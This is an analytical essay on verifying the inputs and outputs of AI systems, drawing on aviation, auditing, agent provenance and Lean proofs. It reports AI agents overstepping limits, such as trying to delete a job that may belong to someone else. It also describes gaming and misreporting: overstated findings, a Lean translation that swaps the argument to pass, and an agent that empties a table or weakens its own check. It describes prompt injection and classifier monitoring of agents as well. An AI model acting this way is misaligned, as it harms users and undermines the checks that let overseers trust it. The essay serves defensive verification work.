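But the calculation uses only the file, the signature and the key, so the result is the same whether the database address in the file is right or wrong. If a colleague signs a file that contains a typing mistake, the signature is valid and the address is still wrong. If he signed a correct file last month and the team moved the customer accounts last week, the signature is still valid. A trusted timestamp would show that the file is a month old, which might prompt someone to check it, but wouldn't show whether the address had changed since.

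Authenticity can support accuracy indirectly. If the insurer knows that a medical report came from a particular clinic, and that clinic's reports are nearly always right, then this one is probably right too. That conclusion depends on the clinic's track record, though, because the signature only shows that the report came from the clinic.

In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, a digital signature requirement would probably have exposed the false transcripts, because the transcriber had not made them and wouldn't have signed them. It wouldn't have helped with the candidate who falsely listed Lisbon on his CV, because he wrote the CV himself and nobody altered it. An employer that cares where he lives needs another source, such as an official record of his address.

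### Where a guard gets its picture of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar reasoning to machines such as self-driving cars. A car's perception software builds a "local model", a picture of the road and everything on it, which other software uses to choose an action. Engineers can add a guard, a separate component that checks each proposed action and can override it. How far they should trust the guard depends on where it gets its own picture of the road.

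| Source of the guard's picture | Assurance for the whole system |
|---|---|
| The main system's AI perception | None that would justify a strong claim |
| Its own AI perception, never compared with the main system's | No better than sharing the main system's picture |
| One picture built from several different AI perception systems | Weak |
| Its own conventional sensors and software, which engineers understand fully | Strong, for the hazards they can detect |

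A guard that shares the main system's picture of the world inherits any errors in that picture, even if the guard's own code is perfect. Engineers might prove mathematically that the guard will never let a car hit an object in the picture, but the car could still hit a pedestrian who is missing from it.

Giving the guard its own AI perception system could help, but unless something compares its picture of the world with the main system's, the guard still relies on a picture that nobody has good grounds to trust. Keeping two separate pictures also makes false alarms hard to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to have different perception systems contribute to a single picture, so that the software has to resolve any conflict between the systems.

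They rate the result as only weakly assured. On their rough scale, weak assurance might correspond to about one failure in 1,000, and strong assurance to one in a billion. The systems may all fail on the same difficult scenes, and combining them can introduce new faults. The car in the Uber crash in Tempe had no good rule for handling disagreement between its sources of information. Its radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) both detected Elaine Herzberg. But over about four seconds the software switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never established where she was heading.

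Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss software that uses its recent picture of its surroundings to predict what its sensors should detect next. It treats a large error as a reason to investigate. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes from view, it must still exist, so something may be hiding it, such as a white truck against white clouds. The software can add a possible truck to its picture and change lanes as a precaution.

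The strongest arrangement uses a backup that doesn't depend on AI. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft reaches the boundary. This works because engineers understand both systems thoroughly and the aircraft's position alone determines whether it's safe.

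On a city street, conventional sensors and software can detect that something is ahead and brake, but they can't recognise most of what a driver has to deal with. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems, some of which use AI perception, were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side collisions at intersections. A backup like this can give strong assurance only for the few hazards it covers. A car that repeatedly braked hard would also be unpleasant and perhaps dangerous.

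For this reason, they suggest combining a backup with an AI-based guard. Suppose the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The backup would register only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. The guard, which is more cautious than the main system, could change lanes earlier. The guard makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, and the backup provides the assurance. Nuclear power stations are arranged similarly: one system limits unsafe operation, and a separate, highly assured one shuts the reactor down if the first fails.

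Designers can also simplify the task until conventional perception is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track instead of a shared road. The developer's company could similarly keep all its test databases on a separate server. An ordinary program could then block any deletion outside that server without interpreting what a record means.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

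In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software on each plane acted on false readings from a single sensor. The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. These engines would make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

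Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Mechanics had replaced its left sensor the day before. An earlier repair had left the replacement miscalibrated, and it read about 21 degrees higher than the right sensor. A test after installation should have exposed the error, but nobody detected it.

As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. It went on shaking for most of the flight. The displays also warned that the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings disagreed, and then that their altitude readings did too. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS became active and pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again with switches on his control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again. He countered it more than 20 times in a little over five minutes.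 He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training, so the pilots had never been told about it. The first officer spent much of the flight working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the instructions for stopping the stabiliser were in a different one. The aircraft's software could alert the crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge, which this aircraft didn't have. The crew saw several effects of the false reading, but no display showed that it was the cause.

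The previous crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. But they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find that solution, and MCAS activated 12 times in the meantime. The aircraft's certification had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within seconds.

After Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, regulators grounded the fleet. The US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2020), explains why the aircraft's electronics accepted the bad reading. A unit between the sensors and the flight computers labels each value "valid" unless it detects a fault in the sensor's electrical circuit. A bent or miscalibrated sensor can have a working circuit, so the unit passes on its false reading as valid. Engineers call this "valid erroneous" data. The label was evidence of the signal's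 integrity, meaning that it had arrived intact, but the reading was inaccurate.

Boeing's new software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and switches on a warning light. A 21-degree difference is well over this limit. Boeing based the limit on the precision of the sensors and the normal difference in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. An error of five degrees could still go undetected, and so could a larger one if both sensors were wrong by the same amount. The FAA therefore required a separate test of both sensors before each aircraft returned to service, using a device that holds the sensor at a known angle. The repair manual now also includes an independent check for miscalibration.

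When the two sensors disagree, the software turns MCAS off without determining which one is right. This is acceptable because the pilots can fly without MCAS, which operates only in conditions that an airliner rarely enters. If the aircraft couldn't do without the function, the designers would need a third source or some other way to choose between the sensors.

If the unit instead detects a broken sensor circuit, MCAS keeps operating on the other sensor, with nothing to compare it against. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Boeing had also limited the damage a false reading could do. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. These limits matter because the comparison can't catch every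 error.

The redesign also changed the crew's role. Under the new rule, safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. The directive summarised in the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* requires that pilots get an alert when the sensors disagree, whether or not the airline bought the gauge. But by the time they have to interpret the warnings, the software should already have stopped MCAS from acting on the bad reading.

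### Confirming a missile attack

Turning off MCAS is safe, but an officer who receives a missile warning has no safe default, because ignoring a real attack and responding to a false one could both be catastrophic. The United States therefore looks for confirmation from sensors that use different physical effects, a principle known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared light from a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars can detect radio waves that bounce off the missile once it has risen above the horizon. Sunlight on a cloud might fool an infrared sensor, but it wouldn't produce a radar echo. Officers assess how far the sensors agree before national leaders decide what to do.

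In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. He was right, and according to later accounts, sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the error. However, the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because real missiles would have taken several minutes to come into the radars' view. During those minutes, the radars could neither confirm nor contradict the satellite report.

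On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command posts displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that their sensors had detected no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes. The screens all received data from the same system, so their agreement didn't confirm the attack. The stations provided an independent check because the training data hadn't reached them.

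Independent verification takes time. A bank verifying a loan applicant's income can wait until the next day, but a long-range missile takes only about half an hour to cross between continents, and waiting for radar uses up part of that.

### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors have to give an opinion on a company's accounts while getting most of their information from the company. According to AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. The standard also rates evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else, and original documents as more reliable than copies.

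Suppose an auditor wants to know how much money a company has in the bank. The company's own ledger is the weakest evidence. A bank statement is better, but if the company supplies it, the company could have altered it. A reply sent straight from the bank to the auditor is better still. Recent amendments to AS 1105 cover outside information that the company passes to the auditor electronically. The auditor has to find out where the information came from, and either test whether the company has modified it or test the company's controls over it.

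The auditor can't always go to an outside source. A list of unpaid customer invoices, for example, comes from the company's own records. Before relying on such a list, the auditor must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls that are supposed to ensure them. To test accuracy, the auditor can pick entries from the list and look for a delivery record for each one. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with the delivery records and check that each one led to an entry on the list.

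Organisations that use AI could easily forget to check that their inputs are complete. An AI system can analyse every invoice on a list correctly and still give a misleading total because some invoices are missing. Checking the listed invoices won't reveal the missing ones.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows why it matters who supplies the evidence. In June 2020, Wirecard said that €1.9 billion it had listed as cash in the bank probably didn't exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about accounts that supposedly held large sums. EY called it an elaborate fraud involving several parties. A second source provides little independent evidence if it is cooperating with the first, as the trustee may have been.

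### Checking the sources an agent uses

A language-model agent may read hundreds of pages and files in one task. Nobody can find a second source for every sentence, so designers have to decide which sources the agent should use for which purpose.

Arvan and colleagues did this for their agent by choosing a preferred source for each kind of finding: the funder's project page for a US government research grant, the official registry for a clinical trial, and the outlet's own page for news coverage. Two staff members then reviewed the agent's 507 findings about ten researchers, opening each source before accepting, editing or rejecting the finding.

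Ninety-three of the findings were rejected by at least one reviewer. In 45 of these, the main problem was the source. Thirty-three relied on a weak source, such as a directory page, eight gave none, and four had a broken or mismatched link. Most of the others overstated the researcher's achievements or contribution. Telling an agent which sources to prefer evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use them, but a reviewer who has to open the source can quickly notice when it doesn't.

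Each reviewer typically spent 14 minutes on a researcher with about 45 findings, or around 20 seconds per finding. That may be enough to see whether a page supports a claim, but it's hardly enough to check whether the page is right. Some of the agent's sources also depend on the people they describe. Researchers maintain their own ORCID entries, for instance, so an entry is good evidence of what a researcher claims to have done but weaker evidence that they did it. The study included no deliberately false findings, so it can't show how many the reviewers would have missed.

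### Recording where a value came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. A useful record for an agent would include the source, when the information was retrieved, and any step that changed it, such as a summary by another model. The surrounding software should keep this record, because an agent that invents a number could also invent a source for it.

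The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented, because it has no record of where the number came from. In its March 2026 account, Anthropic reports that giving the classifier the full results of the agent's actions, along with the agent's own messages, made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted, so supplying those results isn't a simple solution.

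A record of where each input came from could fill part of this gap. Software could note that the job number appeared in a list the agent retrieved two minutes earlier, and pass that fact to the classifier without the rest of the list. Anthropic didn't report testing this, and it would add complexity.

An agent can use a real identifier that refers to the wrong thing. In an incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A provenance record would have confirmed that the identifier was real, but not that the job was the user's. To check that, the software would have to look up who started the job in the system that runs it, then compare that name with the user's.

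Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check its success, its compliance with rules and its important side effects using evidence other than the model's own account. They reviewed research up to August 2026 and found much stronger evidence that agents can act in more places than evidence that anyone can verify what they do there. They recommend giving agents wider powers only where there is evidence of, among other things, sound provenance and reliable detection of failures. Narrow, structured tools make verification easier. If an agent cancels a job through a purpose-built interface, the service can confirm who is asking, check that the request is well formed and record it. This is harder when the agent clicks through a web page.

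### Screening what an agent reads

Text that an agent retrieves can contain instructions as well as information. For example, a web page might include an instruction to send private files somewhere, and an agent that reads the page might obey. Screening is meant to detect such text or limit its influence before the agent acts on it.

Anthropic's auto mode scans web pages, files and other retrieved material before the agent receives them. If something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the software passes it on with a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. A classifier that never receives the retrieved text then checks any action the agent proposes, so the two checks have different weaknesses. The error rates Anthropic published are for the classifier and don't measure how often the scan misses hostile text.

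Anthropic also checks work that one agent passes to another. When an agent delegates a task, the classifier checks whether the task fits what the user asked for. The second agent can't judge this easily, because it receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from a user. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, in case something it read changed its behaviour. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results.

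Arvan and colleagues limit the influence of retrieved text by separating reading from planning. A small model reads the raw web pages and extracts what the agent asked for, and a larger model plans the work and writes the findings from those extracts. Instructions hidden in a page reach only the small model, which has no part in planning. But the larger model depends on the small model's reading of the page, and cannot detect when the small model leaves out an important qualification. Arvan and colleagues' reviewers avoid this dependence by opening the original page.

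Screening looks for hostile instructions and provides little evidence that an input is accurate or up to date. A page with last year's database address contains nothing hostile, so it should pass the scan, as should the developer's configuration file. To find out that the address now leads to customer accounts, she or her software must compare it with a source that reflects last week's move.

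## What input verification changes and what it leaves undone

The insurer could spend money on improving its reviewer or on verifying the documents behind each claim. The better choice depends on where its errors come from.

### An input check or a better reviewer

Suppose the insurer's AI system makes 600 harmful errors in 100,000 claims (these are new, invented figures). False inputs, such as forged medical reports, cause 300 of them. In the other 300, the inputs are true but the system reasons badly from them, perhaps by misapplying a rule in the policy.

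The reviewer reads the same documents the system read. She catches 70% of the reasoning errors but only 5% of the errors from false inputs, because a decision that follows from a convincing forgery looks correct. That leaves 375 errors. The table compares this with three alternatives.

| | Input errors left | Reasoning errors left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 285 | 90 | 375 |
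| Better reviewer, who catches 85% of reasoning errors | 285 | 45 | 330 |
| Original reviewer, plus a check that stops 80% of false inputs | 57 | 90 | 147 |
| The same, but the check stops only 40% of false inputs | 171 | 90 | 261 |

In the second row, training halves the number of reasoning errors that get past the reviewer, but the total falls by only 45. Even if she caught every reasoning error, 285 errors would remain because she and the system rely on the same false documents, an extreme form of correlated failure.

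In the third row, the insurer phones the clinics and stops 240 of the 300 false inputs before the system acts on them. The reviewer catches three of the remaining 60.

In the last row, half the forgers have an accomplice at the clinic who confirms the report over the phone. The call can expose only the other half, so it stops 80% of 150 false inputs, or 40% of the total. The check still prevents more errors than the better reviewer, but half as many as it did without accomplices.

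If false inputs cause only 30 of the 600 errors and bad reasoning causes the other 570, the better reviewer leaves 114 errors. The original reviewer with the 80% input check leaves about 177, so the insurer should train its reviewer first.

The general condition is short. Let *F* be the number of errors from false inputs and *R* the number from bad reasoning. Let *s* be the share of false inputs that the check stops, *d* the share of input errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway, and *g* the improvement in her detection rate for reasoning errors. The input check prevents more errors than the better reviewer if

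s(1 − d)F > gR

With the figures above, this becomes 0.76*F* > 0.15*R*, so the check is better if false inputs cause more than about 99 of the 600 errors. If accomplices reduce *s* to 40%, false inputs have to cause more than about 170. The insurer can also do both, which would leave 102 errors in the original example.

Improving the AI system makes input checks more important. If the developers cut reasoning errors from 300 to 30 and false inputs still caused 300, the original reviewer would leave 294 errors, 285 of them from false inputs. Better reasoning cannot repair a false premise, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out about automated deduction, in which software derives conclusions from stated premises. Some methods can guarantee that the conclusions follow, but whether they are true still depends on the premises.

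To apply the condition, the insurer has to know its mix of errors. Complaints would undercount the errors caused by forgeries, because a customer whose valid claim it refuses will probably complain, but someone it pays because of a forged report won't. A better method is to pick claims at random and verify their documents thoroughly. If forgeries lead to 300 errors in 100,000 claims, a sample of 1,000 should contain about three. Finding none in 1,000 would support a rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the sources used to verify the documents were right.

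### How the safety argument changes

Without an input check, the insurer's case for safety is roughly that a trained person looks at every decision and would notice anything wrong. Much of the evidence on rarity, fatigue and automation bias counts against relying on this, even when no inputs are forged.

With an input check, the insurer still relies on the reviewer to catch reasoning errors. For false inputs, it instead claims that the check covers every input that could do serious harm, that the second source is independent and up to date, and that the response to a disagreement between sources is safe. A critic can challenge each claim separately. For example, the insurer may verify the medical report but take the date of the injury from the claimant. A forger may have an accomplice at the clinic, or the register of clinics may be a year old. An employee under pressure to clear a backlog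 may be able to release a held payment with one click.

These claims are easier to test than a person's alertness. The insurer can feed false reports into a copy of the software and confirm that each one stops a payment. Unlike a person's attention, the software's performance won't decline with repetition. But repeating the same test a thousand times adds little, since a program that stops a payment to one unregistered clinic will normally stop a payment to the next. The testers need many kinds of false report, including some that also corrupt the second source.

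The claims can also stop being true after the system goes into use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring claims that support the main one, using measures called safety performance indicators. For example, if a self-driving car is supposed to keep one metre away from pedestrians, frequent breaches suggest a problem even if the car has hit nobody. The insurer could track the age of its register, the number of disagreements and how often employees override them. A sudden fall in disagreements might mean fewer forgeries, or that the second source has started copying from the first.

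### What people do instead

Somebody has to choose the sources, which takes knowledge of how an industry works, such as who maintains the clinic register and whether a clinic can edit its own entry. An expert can make the choice once for thousands of claims, with time to think and colleagues to challenge it. A bad choice affects all of them, so the choice deserves its own review.

People also have to settle conflicts between sources. If the input check wrongly flags 1% of the claims with true inputs, it raises about 1,000 false alarms along with the 240 real ones, so about one flag in five is real. Checking these flags should hold the reviewer's attention better than reading every decision, since only one decision in 167 contained a harmful error.

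When documents conflict, the reviewer shouldn't choose the one that looks more convincing, because a good forger can make the false one look better. She needs further evidence, such as the clinic's billing record or a call to the doctor, and permission to leave the conflict unresolved and withhold payment while she gets the evidence.

Other questions remain when all the facts are settled. Suppose a claim arrives a day after the deadline because the customer was unconscious in hospital. Every document is genuine and the policy allows the insurer to refuse, but someone still has to decide whether refusing is acceptable.

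A user's purpose can be just as hard to establish from the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model that rewrites a text. The user may be a non-native speaker improving her own essay or a student disguising somebody else's. An automated guard may be unable to distinguish these cases, even if it can confirm that the text is exactly what the user supplied.

### True inputs and bad decisions

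On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and smoke filled the cabin. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the pilots were familiar with earlier 737s, in which the cabin ventilation units were on the right engine, so they concluded that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. They increased power on the damaged left engine, which then failed, and the aircraft crashed at Kegworth in England, killing 47 people.

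Several instruments had correctly indicated that the left engine was faulty, and so had passengers and flight attendants. Because the readings were right, comparing the instruments with each other, as Boeing's new software does with the 737 MAX's two sensors, wouldn't have prevented the crash. The pilots needed something to challenge their interpretation. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an AI co-pilot would have to diagnose the pilots' mistaken belief as well as the engine fault, then direct their attention to the instruments that contradicted that belief.

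A system can also use true inputs unfairly. If developers remove race from the data, a machine learning system may use postcodes as a substitute, and its decisions can then be discriminatory even if every postcode is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest rerunning a decision with a different race or gender and comparing the results. This tests the reasoning directly, but they regard it as weak evidence. Changing the entry for race could also miss discrimination based on postcode.

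Written analysis has a similar problem. Relins and Birks point out that a summary can mislead by giving some true facts too much weight, as well as by omitting evidence. A police summary might correctly report that a suspect was near the scene and owed the victim money, but mention only briefly that the suspect was on a bus at the time of the attack. A reviewer who verified each sentence would find nothing to correct.

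### Missing sources and the cost of checking

Some facts have no second source to check them against. A doctor can verify that a patient had an operation but not how much pain she feels. Only the developer knows what she meant by "old test records", although someone can ask her to be more precise. Much of what a self-driving car's perception system reports also has no second source.

An organisation can still limit what a system does with an unverified fact. The insurer might pay small claims on the customer's word and require other evidence for large ones. When nothing can confirm that records are tests, the developer's software could archive them instead of deleting them. These measures reduce the harm if the input is false, but they don't make it more reliable.

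Checks also take time. If each call to a clinic takes five minutes, verifying 100,000 claims takes about 8,300 hours. In the main example, that prevents 228 errors, or one for every 37 hours of work. If 10,000 high-value claims contain 200 of the 300 false inputs, calling about only those claims would take about 830 hours and prevent 152 errors, or one for every five and a half hours. Once the insurer announces a threshold, though, forgers have a reason to keep their claims just below it.

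Automatic lookups are much cheaper than phone calls, but they can also fail. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that both a check and the response to it add complexity and may introduce new failures. If the software holds every payment whenever the clinic register is offline, an outage at another organisation could leave thousands of honest customers waiting. Releasing payments during an outage would let a forger avoid the check by waiting for an outage or causing one.

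### Results that can be accepted however they were produced

Input checks don't catch the reasoning errors in the insurer's total. For some tasks, another kind of check can catch such errors without anyone examining the reasoning.

Suppose an AI system produces a hospital rota. The hospital requires two nurses on each ward at all times and at least 11 hours' rest between shifts. An ordinary program can check a rota against these rules in a moment. If the rota satisfies them, it makes no difference whether a language model, a manager or a random process produced it.

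Bloomfield and Rushby apply this principle to plans, schedules, software and physical designs. If well-understood tools can verify a design, people can accept it without trusting the AI system that proposed it. They describe a similar check for decisions that come with explanations. A lender's system might explain that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A separate program could reject the decision if that explanation conflicted with the lender's policy. They advise caution with this second check because a system can produce manipulated explanations.

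The strongest form of verification combines an unreliable finder with a trusted checker. An AI system may search for a solution by any method, but a small, well-tested program accepts or rejects it. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains that this is safe because a mistake by the finder can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass. A higher error rate in the finder therefore makes people wait longer for an answer without making wrong answers more frequent.

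The rota check still depends on its inputs. If the staff list includes a nurse who resigned last week, the program may approve a rota that leaves a ward short.

Many tasks have no such check. A design can be too original for the tools that would normally test it. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an asymmetric aeroplane, which a simulator written for ordinary aeroplanes might not handle. They also know of no reliable way to analyse a strategy for a real-world situation before anyone tries it. They think the only automated option, apart from the critic used to train the system, may be to ask a different AI system whether the strategy seems plausible.

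A check can be only as good as its specification, the statement of what a result must satisfy to count as correct. For example, a rota can satisfy both of the hospital's rules and still give one nurse every night shift for a month. The program would be correct to accept that rota, so the hospital would need better rules to prevent it.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Automatic checking is most rigorous in mathematical proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions. A person who trusts the checker doesn't need to read the proof, which may be thousands of lines long.

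She does need to read the theorem. Eigner and colleagues separate three things: the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool checks (here, the formal statement and its proof), and the verdict the tool returns. Lean gives excellent grounds for trusting the verdict on the artefact, but none for thinking that the artefact expresses the author's claim. If an AI system translates the claim wrongly, Lean can correctly accept a proof of a different claim.

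Eigner and colleagues illustrate the problem using the claim that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The largest value is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if its author meant exactly 0.37, but true if he meant 0.37 to two decimal places. Their software tested both readings, and Lean accepted a disproof of the first and a proof of the second, but it couldn't determine which one the author meant.

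A bad argument can also go unnoticed when its conclusion is true. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, with a faulty proof. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so Lean's acceptance did not show that the original proof was valid.

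An AI system translating a proof into Lean can easily replace the author's argument with a different one when the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the result. The system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and a different argument passes that test as well as a faithful translation does.

Whether the substitution matters depends on what someone wants to know. Eigner and colleagues call a formal version statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. An engineer who wants to use a theorem needs only a statement-faithful version, but a referee judging whether a paper's argument is sound needs one that is also argument-faithful.

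### The Navier–Stokes proof

A recent proof illustrates two gaps. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that it becomes infinitely fast at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper, written by an AI model, arguing that this can happen, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

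Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper's proof with the Lean version and found differences. One estimate in the paper limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives (rates of change) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it proves less from a stronger assumption. For a second estimate, the Lean version uses a different method and gets a different bound. Lean's acceptance of its version therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

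They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people have good reason to believe the theorem, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check it themselves.

The other gap is between the official problem and its purpose. The Clay Institute's statement, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Three mathematicians have since shown that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case.

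The force in the proof is contrived and wouldn't occur in nature. One could still defend the official wording, since all known fluids are under some external force, as Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach OpenAI used, points out. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but thinks the most important problem is still open.

Here the specification was public, and experts had 26 years to study it. Most organisations write theirs in an afternoon.

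### Checking the specification

Software developers face the same problem when they ask an AI system for a program and a proof that it works. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the job into writing a formal specification, writing code to satisfy it, and proving that the code does. Once the specification is right, software can check the other two steps. Software can also check a specification for errors of form, but passing those checks doesn't show that the specification matches what the user wanted.

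*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that when developers accept AI-written code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check it against their intentions. These specifications range from a few tests, which cover only selected cases, to complete descriptions of a program's behaviour. The argument is persuasive about scale, since reading a page of requirements takes less time than reading thousands of lines of code. But a person still has to check that the specification matches what the developers intended.

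The developer could specify that no test records remain in the table after her deletion. An empty table satisfies this, so an agent could pass the check by deleting every customer record too. She also needs to specify that all customer records remain unchanged.

She can find such gaps by testing the specification on results she knows are bad. An empty table should fail, as should a table missing one customer or one that still contains all the test records. Eigner and colleagues propose a related test for formal claims, which is to change one condition or number and rerun the check. If the check still passes when it should now fail, it wasn't using that condition or number.

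Ambiguous words such as "old" need separate treatment, since "old" might mean created more than a year ago or unused for a year. Software can apply both readings to a copy of the table. If they select the same rows, the ambiguity doesn't affect this deletion. Otherwise, the developer has to choose between them, and she should do so before the agent starts. The agent shouldn't be able to change the specification afterwards, because it could then pass by weakening the test.

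Agreement among several AI systems is limited evidence that a specification is right because, as Eigner and colleagues warn, the systems may have misread the claim in the same way. Jarmak gives an extreme case, in which two graders that approve everything agree 100% of the time. She distinguishes whether a check ran properly on the right version from whether its standard can separate acceptable from unacceptable work, and a perfect record on the first is no evidence about the second. Eigner and colleagues cite a programming example in which a substantial share of AI-written solutions that had counted as correct failed once researchers made the tests more thorough.

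Their own proposal leaves four decisions to people. Before the tools run, a person states the claims and what would count as success. She then reviews how the software interpreted anything ambiguous. After an audit compares the formal versions with the original claims, she decides what to do about each mismatch. Finally, she accepts or rejects the verdicts. The software flags claims that are ambiguous or that the tools disagree on.

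If every tool misreads a claim in the same way, nothing will flag the error. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and it is a real concern in their demonstration because one AI system wrote the formal versions for all the tools. They tested only two claims and didn't carry out the audit, so nobody yet knows how many mismatches the method would find or how much time it would save.

Software can't completely take over the comparison either. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can do in every case. Individual translations may still be checkable, just as programmers can often show that a particular program stops. But Bastounis and colleagues describe their own manual comparison as delicate and highly time-consuming,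 and in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version.

Mathematicians agree on what a proof has to do, but Relins and Birks argue that most of what people now ask general-purpose AI to do has no agreed standard of success. A police force could require a case summary to name every witness and quote each one accurately, and software could check both. But the force couldn't specify in advance how much weight the suspect's bus journey deserves. An officer has to judge that from the file and the decision the summary is meant to inform.
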